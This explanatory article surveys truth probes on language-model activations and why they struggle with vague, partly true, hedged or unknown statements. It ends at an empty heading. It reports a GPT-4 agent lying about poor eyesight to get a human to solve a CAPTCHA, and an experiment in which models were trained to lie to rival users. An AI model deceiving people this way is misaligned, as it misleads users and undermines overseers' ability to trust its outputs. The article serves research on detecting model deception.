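# Limits of truth probes on statements that are partly true or matters of degree

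## How truth probes work, and the kinds of statement that are not simply true or false

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a large language model and predicts whether a statement is true. Researchers build these probes because a model's output doesn't reliably show what the model has learned. A model sometimes produces a falsehood because it lacks better information, and sometimes produces one that contradicts what it writes elsewhere. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites the case of a GPT-4 agent that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep robots out, by claiming to have poor eyesight. The agent had just written in its private notes that it should not reveal it was a robot. Those notes revealed the lie, but a probe would be most useful when no such notes exist.

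Nearly all truth probes learn from sentences that are clearly true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". Much of what people and models write is less clear-cut. They say that somebody is "fairly tall" or that a drug "may help", or they write a summary that gets two facts right and one wrong. How a probe handles such sentences depends on choices researchers make when building it, starting with which of the model's internal activations they read.

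### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list for every token from the previous layer's output (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Probing the Geometry of Truth*). The model makes its prediction from the last layer's lists. An activation is the list, or vector, of numbers that a layer computes for one token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) focuses on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. In this model, a sentence of ten tokens yields 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers, and most truth probes use only one of those activations.

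Probes usually read the activation over the last token, often the full stop. In these models each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last position has access to the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark also had more direct evidence for using this position. They asked a model to label the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, then replaced single activations with those the model had computed for the same text about Toronto, and measured how far the answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Replacements made a difference in three places: over the name of the city, over the end of the statement including its full stop, and over the last tokens before the answer. The activations over the name presumably represent the city and those over the last tokens the answer, so Marks and Tegmark inferred that those over the end of the statement probably represent its truth value, and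 built their probes there.

### Building a linear probe

Most methods start with a collection of statements labeled true or false. Marks and Tegmark generated most of theirs from templates: "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'", and comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They added negated versions and compounds joined with "and" or "or". Templates make it easier to remove superficial cues that reveal the label. If most sentences ending in "China" were true, a probe could do well by detecting the word "China", so Marks and Tegmark drew countries for the false sentences at the same rates as they appear in the true ones. Garg (2026) generalizes this precaution in *How High Is 0.6?*, treating a probe's score as evidence about the model only to the extent that it exceeds a floor, which is the score that simple features of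 the input reach on their own.

Next, the researcher runs every statement through the model and saves one activation, h, for each, always from the same layer and token position. Poulis and colleagues did this with 1,594 statements about cities, half of them true, and set 30 percent aside for testing.

Then comes the fitting. A linear probe, the commonest kind, consists of a vector w, as long as h, and a single number b:

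score = w·h + b

The product w·h is found by multiplying each number in h by the matching number in w and adding up the results. It measures how far h lies along the direction of w, which is the truth direction. The offset b sets the point along that direction where the score is zero. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average activation from every h beforehand, which makes b unnecessary. A positive score counts as true and a negative one as false. To convert the score to a number between 0 and 1, researchers use the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which turns 0 into 0.5, 2 into about 0.88 and −2 into about 0.12.

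The simplest way to find w is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones. Marks and Tegmark call the result a mass-mean probe. Suppose that activations had two numbers instead of 4,096, that the true statements averaged (3, 1) and that the false ones averaged (1, 1). Then w is (2, 0), and placing the zero point halfway between the averages makes b equal to −4. A new statement with the activation (2.5, 7) scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 7 − 4 = 1, which the logistic function turns into 0.73. The 7 doesn't affect the score, even though it is far from both training averages, because true and false statements have the same average in that coordinate and its weight is therefore 0.

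Logistic regression starts from arbitrary values of w and b and computes the probability p that the probe assigns to "true" for each training statement. It adds a penalty of −log p if the statement is true and −log(1 − p) if it is false, then adjusts w and b slightly to lower the total penalty. Poulis and colleagues repeat this for 1,000 steps at each layer.

Logistic regression and the mean difference can pick different directions from the same data. This can happen when the statements also vary in another feature, which the model represents along a line that is not at right angles to the line for truth. Logistic regression tilts w away from the other feature, because the tilt separates the training examples more widely. The mean difference still points from the average false statement to the average true one. Marks and Tegmark show that if both classes have the same bell-shaped spread,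 multiplying the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix (a table of how the activations vary together within each class) gives the logistic-regression direction. Which method is better depends on the use. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports the highest accuracies for logistic regression and for a linear support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between the classes. Mean-difference probes did reasonably well, and a small neural network did worse despite being more flexible.

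### What Marks and Tegmark found, and what has changed since

In 2023 Marks and Tegmark studied Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the two larger models, true and false statements formed separate clusters. Probes also worked across subjects. After training on number comparisons alone, they classified more than 95 percent of the Spanish translations correctly. Probes trained on probable and improbable text did worse than chance on datasets where true sentences tend to be the improbable ones, which suggests that the truth probes were not merely detecting plausible wording. Marks and Tegmark also added w to the activations of false statements to see whether the model would then label them TRUE. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter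 model, the mean-difference direction from the city statements scored 0.77 and the logistic-regression direction 0.13, although the two kinds of probe classify about equally well. In the largest model the two directions scored almost the same, 0.58 and 0.55.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that a model trained to predict text develops such a direction because true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, so separating true from false helps it predict what comes next. Their toy model, a one-layer network, memorised individual associations within a few steps but took much longer to separate true from false along a line.

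Newer experiments weaken the case for a single truth direction. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one; guessing gives 0.5. At layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on negated statements. Probes still did poorly on counting. One trained on statements about how many of two cities lie in a country scored only 0.57 when there were five cities. The prompt also matters. If the researcher first asks the model whether the statement is correct, the direction for simple facts is almost at right angles to the one found without the question.

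In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that truth probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where a model abandons its earlier answer to agree with the user. Yet one probe trained on all these domains together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model contains many truth directions, some general and some narrow. If they are right, the direction a probe finds depends on which kinds of statement are in its training data and which are left out.

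### Statements that do not fit a true-or-false label

Marks and Tegmark removed unclear statements from their training data because they wanted sentences that were "simple, uncontroversial, and unambiguous". They dropped cities that share a name with another city on their list. Marks, who speaks Spanish, went through the translations by hand and deleted words with several good English equivalents. They also used CommonClaim, a collection of machine-written claims that people had labelled true, false or neither, but kept only the claims unanimously labelled true or false. This filtering made sense for finding out whether models represent truth at all, but it left several different kinds of statement missing or, in one case, present under a label that hides them.

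"A man of 1.78 m is tall" is a borderline case because the word "tall" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, and measuring him more precisely would not settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes such absolute borderline cases from relative ones, which some further method can settle. For example, a boy may look as if he might be obese, and calculating his body mass index may show that he clearly is.

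"France is a hexagon" is approximate. Unlike the example of the tall man, it has no grey zone, because France plainly does not have six straight sides. The sentence is still good enough for somebody sketching a map. One can call it true by a loose standard, or follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and call it a figure of speech, in which case the literal sentence is false and the speaker conveys something else. Anyone labelling data has to choose between these views, since the first makes the label "true" and the second makes it "false".

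A partly true statement has some true parts and some false ones, as in "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Spain". In ordinary logic the whole statement is false, and the datasets label it that way too. Marks and Tegmark made each half of a conjunction true with a probability of 1/√2, about 0.71, so that the whole would be true half the time. About 83 percent of their false conjunctions therefore have exactly one false half. A probe trained on these conjunctions learns to group the partly true ones with those that are entirely false.

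Hedged claims carry a qualification such as "probably", "may" or "roughly". "The parcel probably arrived on Monday" can be a fair statement of the evidence even if the parcel came on Tuesday, so whether the bare claim is true does not determine whether the hedged one is. A hedge can also be precise. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, points out that "two or four or six" expresses uncertainty but, unlike "many", has exact truth conditions.

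An ambiguous sentence has more than one meaning. "Every adult is a child" is true if "child" means somebody's offspring and false if it means a young person. Philosophers disagree over how close ambiguity is to vagueness. Égré treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the possible meanings lie close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" for "tall". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a speaker can clear up an ambiguity by announcing which sense was meant, but cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" by announcing it. This difference matters for probes because more context will often resolve an ambiguity but seldom a borderline case.

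People can disagree about a contested claim even when they agree on the facts. Crosscombe and Lawry (2016) give the example "Cameron is an effective prime minister" in *Exploiting Vagueness for Multi-Agent Consensus*. "Effective" has many dimensions, and people weigh them differently. Égré describes such cases as permissible disagreement, in which neither side need be mistaken. Other disputes are about evidence, and one side is wrong even if nobody can yet show which.

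The last two kinds are statements unknown to the model and statements with no truth value, and neither involves standards or degrees. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, note that the name may not have appeared in a model's training data, in which case the statement is unknown to the model. Another of their test sentences, "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", uses two invented names, so they give it as an example of a statement without a truth value. They define their third class, "neither", by a lack of support in the model's own knowledge, so a statement about a real but unfamiliar city could fall in the same class as one about an invented city.

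### Degree of truth and degree of belief

Some of these statements raise the question of how true they are, and others the question of how confident anyone should be in them. Crosscombe and Lawry illustrate the difference with the statement "Ethel is short". Suppose that everyone below a certain height counts as short and that nobody above some greater height does. Ethel is borderline short if her height falls between the two. We therefore learn something about her height if we learn that she is borderline short, but not if we learn only that nobody knows whether she is short.

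Lack of information and vagueness can each occur without the other. "Ethel is less than 1.4 metres tall" has no borderline cases, but a person who has never met Ethel can still be quite unsure whether it is true. Conversely, *Explaining vague language* (Égré and Spector, 2024) describes someone who knows exactly how tall Gloria is but is still unsure whether she counts as tall.

A degree of truth measures how far a statement is true, on theories that allow values between false and true. A degree of belief, or credence, measures how confident a person or model is that the statement is true. Both run from 0 to 1, as does a probe's output after the logistic function. In *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?*, Emerson (2020) sees little reason to prefer one over the other for a single concept, but finds that they behave differently in whole sentences. For example, if two unrelated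 statements each have a degree of belief of 0.5, joining them with "and" gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the values are instead degrees of truth, the usual rule gives the conjunction the lower of the two values, which is 0.5. So we can't tell from a reading of 0.5 on one simple sentence which quantity a probe has measured.

### Three theories of a borderline statement

Judging whether a probe reads a borderline statement correctly requires a view of what the correct answer is. Philosophers have argued about this for more than two thousand years, largely because of the sorites paradox. Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025), in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*, state the paradox for height. A person of 2.5 metres is tall. Anybody one millimetre shorter than a tall person is also tall. Repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that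 a person ten millimetres high is tall. The second premise must be false, but in classical logic denying it means accepting that there is an exact millimetre at which a person stops being tall. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, counts the degree theory of truth, supervaluationism and the epistemic theory among the most popular responses.

Égré draws a curve for "tall" by assuming that the cutoff is uncertain, centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. On this assumption, a man of 178 cm has about a 0.34 chance of exceeding the cutoff. This number means something different under each of the three theories.

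Degree theorists can take 0.34 as the degree to which it is true that the man is tall. In the most popular version of the theory, truth values are all the real numbers from 0 to 1, an idea familiar to computer scientists from Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy sets. Each millimetre of height then makes a tiny difference to the degree of truth, and the paradox arises from ignoring many of these differences in a row. Critics reply that the theory replaces one artificial boundary with infinitely many, since there is now an exact boundary between statements that are true to degree 0.34 and those that are slightly truer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a complaint about hedging. Someone who would not call the man tall may still say that he is "tall or of average height", but the theory gives an "or" statement only the value of its truer part, so the hedged statement need not be any truer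 than the original. On this theory, a perfect probe would output 0.34, and values between 0 and 1 would measure how true the statement is.

Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine's work of 1975, consider all the acceptable ways of making "tall" precise. They count a statement as true if it is true on all of them and false if it is false on all of them. The man of 1.78 m is tall on some and not on others, so the statement about him has no truth value. On this view, 0.34 might reflect how the possible cutoffs are distributed, but it is not the statement's degree of truth. A perfect probe would need a third output, and it could not compute the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts. For example, "he is tall or he is not tall" is true wherever the cutoff is, even though neither half is true. The theory thus keeps the theorems of classical logic, but it has some odd consequences.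 A supervaluationist has to assert that there is a last millimetre of tallness while denying that any particular millimetre is the last. The third output would also need boundaries, and "borderline" appears to have borderline cases too.

Epistemicists hold that there is an exact millimetre at which a man becomes tall, but that we cannot know which one it is. In Timothy Williamson's 1994 version, the meaning of "tall" depends on how many speakers use the word, in a way too complex to trace. The statement about the man is therefore simply true or false, and 0.34 is a degree of belief. Many philosophers find this unbelievable. Nicholas Smith denies that we can even guess that the threshold for baldness is the 400th hair, which would be strange if there were a fact to guess at. Epistemicists answer that a boundary can exist even if nobody chose it.

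| | "He is tall" | "He is tall or he is not tall" | "He is tall and he is not tall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree theory | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Supervaluationism | neither true nor false | true | false |
| Epistemicism: truth | true or false, nobody can know which | true | false |
| Epistemicism: belief | 0.34 | 1 | 0 |

Epistemicism needs two rows because a perfect probe might report either truth itself or what the model treats as true. A probe for truth itself would have to output 0 or 1, and no one could supply the labels to train or check it. Probing for what the model treats as true is easier. A model that learned the word "tall" from human writing is presumably in no better position than the writers to find the cutoff, so the probe should return something like 0.34. A degree theorist would expect the same output for "He is tall". The two views disagree only on the compound sentences,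 where the degree theorist expects 0.34 for an outright contradiction and the epistemicist expects 0.

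## Why training on clear cases leaves the middle undetermined

A probe trained on statements about cities and translations has no borderline cases to learn from. It still returns a score for "A man of 1.78 m is tall", because w·h + b has a value for every activation. That score depends on which property the probe learned in training, and many properties fit the clear cases.

### Properties that coincide with truth

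A supervised probe learns to predict labels, and labels match the truth only if the researcher gets them right. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) derives two conditions from this. The model must be in a position to know whether a training statement is true, and the researcher must be able to label it beyond dispute. The second condition is harder to meet. It excludes "France is hexagonal", "Barry Bonds is the best baseball player of all time" and the claim that a minimum wage of $15 would raise unemployment. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) adds "humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", and notes that people would most like to know what a model thinks on questions of this kind.

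The undisputed truths that remain are usually also widely believed, easy to check online and accepted by scientists. A probe that detected any of these properties would do about as well on the training and test data as one that detected truth. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to an image classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the grass and the sand, and then mistakes a cow on a beach for a camel.

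Two of the rival properties on their list, "true or ambiguous" and "true and verifiable", coincide with plain truth on clear cases but have opposite consequences for unclear statements. A probe for "true or ambiguous" would classify "France is hexagonal" as true, while a probe for "true and verifiable" would presumably classify it as false, since no further check would settle the matter. The cow problem is easy to fix by adding photographs of cows on sand. The equivalent here would be to add disputed statements to the training data, but somebody would then have to label them.

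### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, the first for how plausible a statement sounds and the second for how true it is. All true training statements lie at (1, 1) and all false ones at (−1, −1). A new statement at (0.8, 0) sounds plausible but is halfway between true and false. With b set to 0, three probes score these statements as follows.

| Direction w | True, (1, 1) | False, (−1, −1) | New, (0.8, 0) |
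|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), plausibility | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| (0, 1), truth | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5), their average | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |

All three probes separate the training statements perfectly, and each training statement gets the same score from all three. After the logistic function, their readings for the new statement are 0.69, 0.50 and 0.60. More data at the same two points would not show which reading is right.

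In practice, the fitting method determines the probe's direction. The difference between the two averages is (2, 2), so a mean-difference probe points along the diagonal, like the third row. Logistic regression also moves w only along the diagonal, because all the training activations lie there. If w starts with unequal weights for plausibility and truth, training never closes the gap between them unless the method penalizes large weights.

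A researcher can rule out plausibility by adding a common misconception, a false statement at (1, −1). The plausibility direction scores it 1 and the average scores it 0, so only the truth direction gets it right. This works because misconceptions are themselves clear cases. It does not work for every property. Add a third number that measures how settled a statement is, with the value 1 for every clear case, whether true or false, and 0 for a borderline one. Now consider the probe

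score = truth + k × (settledness − 1)

The second term is zero for every clear case, so training on clear cases can't determine k. But k does affect a borderline statement whose truth coordinate is 0, which scores −k. If k is −1, the probe detects "true or ambiguous" and gives the statement a 1, the same score as a clearly true statement. If k is 1, it detects "true and settled" and gives the statement a −1. A mean-difference probe would set k to 0, because true and false training statements are equally settled on average, and would therefore place the borderline statement in the middle. That placement would be a result of the method, not evidence about the statement.

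Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and nobody knows in advance which properties they represent or how similar the directions for those properties are. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that Qwen models represent an argument's validity (whether its conclusion follows from its premises) along a direction similar to the one for plausibility. The directions for common belief and truth seem to be further apart. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe that separated a past era's beliefs from what that era considered false had a direction almost at right angles to the truth probe's. Truth probes may still track coherence or likelihood on plausible-sounding falsehoods, according to the same paper.

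### Negated and reworded statements

Levinstein and Herrmann found probes that had learned something other than truth. They started from a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who had trained small neural networks on statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. Hardly any of these statements contained a "not". Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on activations from LLaMA 30b, an early Meta model with 60 layers, and kept the best of ten for each test. They left scientific facts out of the training data, and on those statements the probes were right 81 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the layer.

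They then negated the facts, producing sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, which is worse than guessing. When they added the original versions of the test statements and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data, accuracy rose only to between 53 and 60 percent. A probe that detected whether the things named in a sentence belong together would behave much like the first set of probes, since "earth" and "sun" belong together with or without "doesn't".

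Later work found the fault in the probes rather than the model. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained new probes directly on negated statements, and these separated true from false as well as before. So the activations of the newer models they studied do distinguish true negations from false ones, but a probe trained on affirmative sentences can miss the distinction. Poulis and colleagues show how this can happen inside one model. They compared a direction that reverses when a sentence contains "not" with one that stays the same. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38 percent of the truth-related variation and the stable one for about 10 percent. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and in the middle layers the stable direction became dominant. Affirmative sentences alone can't be used to tell the two directions apart, because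 both rank those sentences correctly.

Haller and colleagues mainly studied a different kind of change, which preserves meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar the altered text was using perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. They trained and tested new probes on each altered version, more than 2,000 probes in all, so that a poor result would reflect the model's activations and not a probe's failure to transfer from one version to another.

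With Llama 3.1 8B and simple true-or-false statements, AUROC was at least 0.96 on the original wording and fell steadily as perplexity rose. It fell for linear probes, for neural networks and for a method that asks the model. Keeping only the questions that the model answered correctly did not help. The decline was steepest for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and Gemma-3 4B hardly declined at all. Translation lowered AUROC more than the other changes did without noticeably raising perplexity, so perplexity does not fully explain the decline.

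Hedged and vague sentences tend to be longer and less formulaic than "The city of Paris is in France". If unfamiliar wording alone brings the activations of true and false statements closer together, a probe can give a middling score to a sentence that isn't vague. An experiment on vague statements therefore needs a control group of plainly true and false statements in equally unusual wording.

### Training a probe without labels

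If unclear statements are left out because training requires labels, one could try training without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced such a method, contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It relies on the fact that if a statement is true, its negation is false.

The method takes a set of yes-no questions and writes each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It records an activation for each version. The words "Yes" and "No" would give the versions away, so it subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations and does the same for "No". A linear probe and the logistic function then turn the two activations into two numbers, p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true. Training adjusts w and b to make the following loss small, averaged over all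 questions:

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises a pair whose probabilities do not add up to 1. With this term alone, the probe could assign 0.5 to every statement. The second term prevents this by penalising the smaller probability, so the loss is lowest when one probability is near 0 and the other is near 1.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
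| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.34 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Both a degree theorist and an epistemicist could accept the pair 0.34 and 0.66 for the man of 1.78 m, but its loss is more than eleven times that of 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is the same for 0.9 and 0.1 as for 0.1 and 0.9, so it rewards the probe for putting a borderline statement on one side, whichever side that is. Burns and colleagues describe the second term of the loss as the law of excluded middle, by which they mean that every statement must be either true or false. Philosophers usually call that principle bivalence, and degree theorists and supervaluationists deny it for borderline cases.

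Training can push a probe's probabilities towards 0 and 1 without any change in what the model represents. Suppose a pair has raw scores of 0.4 and −0.4, which the logistic function turns into probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying w by ten changes the scores to 4 and −4 and the probabilities to 0.98 and 0.02. The loss drops from 0.16 to less than 0.001, though the activations are unchanged. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that such a probe can at best show which side a model favours, not how confident it is. Burns and colleagues limited their method to questions with a well-defined answer, and they list cases that "aren't clear-cut" as future work.

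The method did respectably on clear questions. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, it was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the models directly and 83.7 percent for logistic regression with labels. Levinstein and Herrmann got worse results when they tried it on LLaMA 30b with simple statements and their negations. The loss was close to zero, but accuracy was only between 50 and 57 percent. The lowest possible accuracy is 50 percent, because the evaluation counts whichever of the two labellings fits better. Most of these probes had learned to detect the word "not". At one layer, they gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012, whether the sentences were true or false.

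Better preprocessing might hide the "not", but consistency alone cannot single out truth. For the property "true and widely believed", the probabilities that a statement has it and does not have it add up to 1, just as they do for truth, so a probe for this property satisfies the first term perfectly. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) likewise dispute the claim that few features other than knowledge have the required structure. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that the direction found by the method is one of many, all at right angles to each other, that classify about equally well.

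### Four standards for a belief

Supervised probes are trained for accuracy, while contrast-consistent search optimizes for coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither is enough, and propose four standards that a representation should meet to a reasonable degree before it is useful to call it a belief.

Accuracy requires that the readings be mostly right on settled claims the model should be able to answer correctly. Coherence requires that they fit together logically, stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and extend to combinations with "and", "or" and "not". Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work across subjects, so that a probe for beliefs about cities also works for numbers or plants. Use requires that the model rely on the representation when it produces its output. A researcher can test this by editing the representation and checking whether the model's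 answers change as expected.

Accuracy doesn't help with borderline statements because measuring it requires known answers, but coherence can be checked without them. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's confidence in "even" and in "odd" should still add up to 1. The same condition can be applied to "He is tall" and "He is not tall". It rules out some readings, but 0.34 and 0.66 satisfy it just as well as 0.8 and 0.2. Coherence also favors some theories of vagueness over others. Herrmann and Levinstein want degrees of belief to obey the axioms of probability, which give "He is tall or he is not tall" a value of 1. A degree theorist who expects 0.66, the higher of the two values, would regard a probe that met this standard as wrong.

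Testing for use seems more promising. Marks and Tegmark did this for clear cases when they added w to the activations of false statements. In a similar experiment, researchers could move an activation only part of the way and check whether the model starts to hedge. But the result would be hard to interpret. Herrmann and Levinstein note that no comprehensive tests for use exist, because nobody understands the overall procedure a model uses to turn its beliefs into text.

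### Testing where the candidates disagree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how much two probes can differ after passing the same test. In its experimental game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model should tell the truth if the user is an ally and lie if the user is a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials gets identical labels whether its designer wants it to detect the truth or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for one and its AUROC for the other must add up to 1.

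Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, an almost complete reversal. Probes trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. In two other models, which had learned to give rivals the same answer every time, the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969, so training on ally trials alone doesn't always produce a reversal.

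A second comparison used Llama-3.1-8B, which was instructed to deceive rivals and given no extra training. Jayabahu varied the wording of the instructions and compared a probe trained afresh for each wording with a single probe trained on a reference wording. For one wording, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same set of rival trials, one probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

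The experiment has two limits. The probes trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, and they may have been reading a copy of the bit, which appears in the prompt. In a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe on Gemma was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is hard to explain by copying. However, none of the models in that version deceived reliably.

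A probe should be tested on cases where the properties it might have learned would give different scores. Such cases are easy to find for truth and plausibility, because misconceptions are plausible but false, and some facts sound absurd. For truth and settledness, these cases are the borderline statements. Jayabahu could train on rival trials because the game supplied the correct bit for each. No comparable source supplies the correct score for "A man of 1.78 m is tall", and the theories of vagueness give different scores.

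Balancing the training data can rule out some of the other features that a probe might use to predict the labels. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer trivia questions, appended "True" or "False" to each answer, and trained a neural-network probe to predict whether the appended word was correct. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the length of an answer nor the appended word predicted the label by itself. In Gemma-2-2b, an ordinary probe did slightly better than the balanced probe on the dataset used for training, with an AUROC of 0.769 against 0.759. On a dataset that neither probe had trained on, the balanced probe scored 0.745 and the ordinary probe 0.654. The balanced probe also scored higher in four of the other five comparisons on new data, although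 part of the gain may come from reading a different token.

With this kind of balancing, a probe may still be detecting plausibility rather than truth, because the word "True" fits a plausible answer in most of the cases where it fits a correct one. Some answers were also neither right nor wrong. One test dataset contains questions about obscure and ambiguous names, and the models often replied with a question about which person or thing was meant. The automatic scoring counted these replies as incorrect.

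### What transfer between datasets shows

Defenders of truth probes can argue that a probe that had learned some accidental property would fail when the subject changed, whereas many of the probes trained by Marks and Tegmark and by Ying and colleagues kept working. To check whether wording could explain such results, Garg trained a classifier on short word sequences alone. Trained on statements about cities and their negations and tested on negated translations, the classifier scored 0.50, while the corresponding probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99. Contrast-consistent search also transfers. Burns and colleagues trained it on Amazon reviews, where the question is whether a review is positive, and it averaged 71.8 percent on other tasks.

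Some probes fail when the comparison is reversed. When trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", the probe for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 was right only 7 percent of the time, and the one for the 70-billion model 55 percent. Garg's wording classifier got every answer wrong on this test, because the same pair of numbers that makes one sentence true makes the other false. Still, the successes are too many and too varied to be coincidence. They rule out other explanations, such as that the probes detect a style of writing or a set of familiar names, and make it likely that the better probes track something close to truth on statements that are clearly true or false.

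Transfer scores don't rule out that a probe tracks "true and settled" or "true or ambiguous" instead of truth. These properties coincide with truth in every one of these factual datasets, because the builders had to leave out statements they could not label. Adding more datasets of this kind would not change that. Transfer scores also don't measure what a probe does between the extremes. Two probes could both give clearly true statements a 1 and clearly false ones a −1, but score "a man of 1.78 m is tall" at 0.9 and −0.9. Both would have a perfect AUROC on every test made up of clear cases. Finding out which of them a real probe resembles requires running the real probe on the same statement about men of 1.60 m, 1.78 m and 2 m and comparing the scores.

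## Statements that are neither true nor false, and probes with a third class

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested probes on statements about cities, drugs and words that do not exist. They also trained a probe with a third output for these statements, and concluded that language models encode "a third type of signal", distinct from true and false. People can agree to label such statements "neither" without settling any question about vagueness. Whether a borderline or partly true statement would produce the same signal depends on what the third class contains.

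### Missing support and divided support

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define their classes by how much support a statement has in what the model learned during training. A statement is true for the model if its support reaches a threshold, false if its negation's support reaches a threshold, and neither if both fall short. Suppose both thresholds are 0.8. "Paris is in France" might have support of 0.99 and its negation 0.01, which makes the statement true. The model has learned nothing for or against a statement about the invented city of Staakess, so the statement and its negation might each have support of 0.05, which makes the statement neither true nor false.

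The Staakess pair adds up to only 0.1, so these numbers can't be ordinary probabilities. The definition uses the notation of probability, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject the assumption that the support for a statement and for its negation must add up to 1. Contrast-consistent search builds this assumption into its loss, which would be 0.81 for the Staakess pair and 0.25 for a pair of 0.5 and 0.5.

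If the support is 0.34 for "He is tall" and 0.66 for "He is not tall", neither reaches 0.8, so the man of 1.78 m would fall into the same class as Staakess. But the model has the information it needs about him, since the sentence states his height and its training data contains many uses of "tall". His support is divided between the two statements, whereas for Staakess it is missing. The definition covers both situations, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also mention contested and underspecified claims as statements that a two-way probe cannot represent. But a probe learns from examples, and all the examples of "neither" in their datasets are of missing support.

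### What they reject in earlier probes

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticize three assumptions behind most truth probes. One is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single line, which leaves no separate place for statements that are neither.

Another assumption is that human labels match what the model has learned, which fails for a real city that is absent from the model's training data. The criticism also applies to the probe's scores, because passing them through the logistic function does not make them probabilities. A score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe separates true from false badly at that layer, and without calibration nobody can tell which.

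They also dispute the practice of probing only the last token. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" is neither true nor false until the word "Latvia", and a probe applied only at the full stop relies on the model still representing the statement's truth value there. A mean-difference probe on Llama-3-8B gave confident scores to words such as "the" and "city", before the sentence had made any claim. In one example, it correctly scored a false statement 0.39 at the full stop, but the text continued with a question, and the score at the question mark was 0.95.

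### Inventing the neither statements

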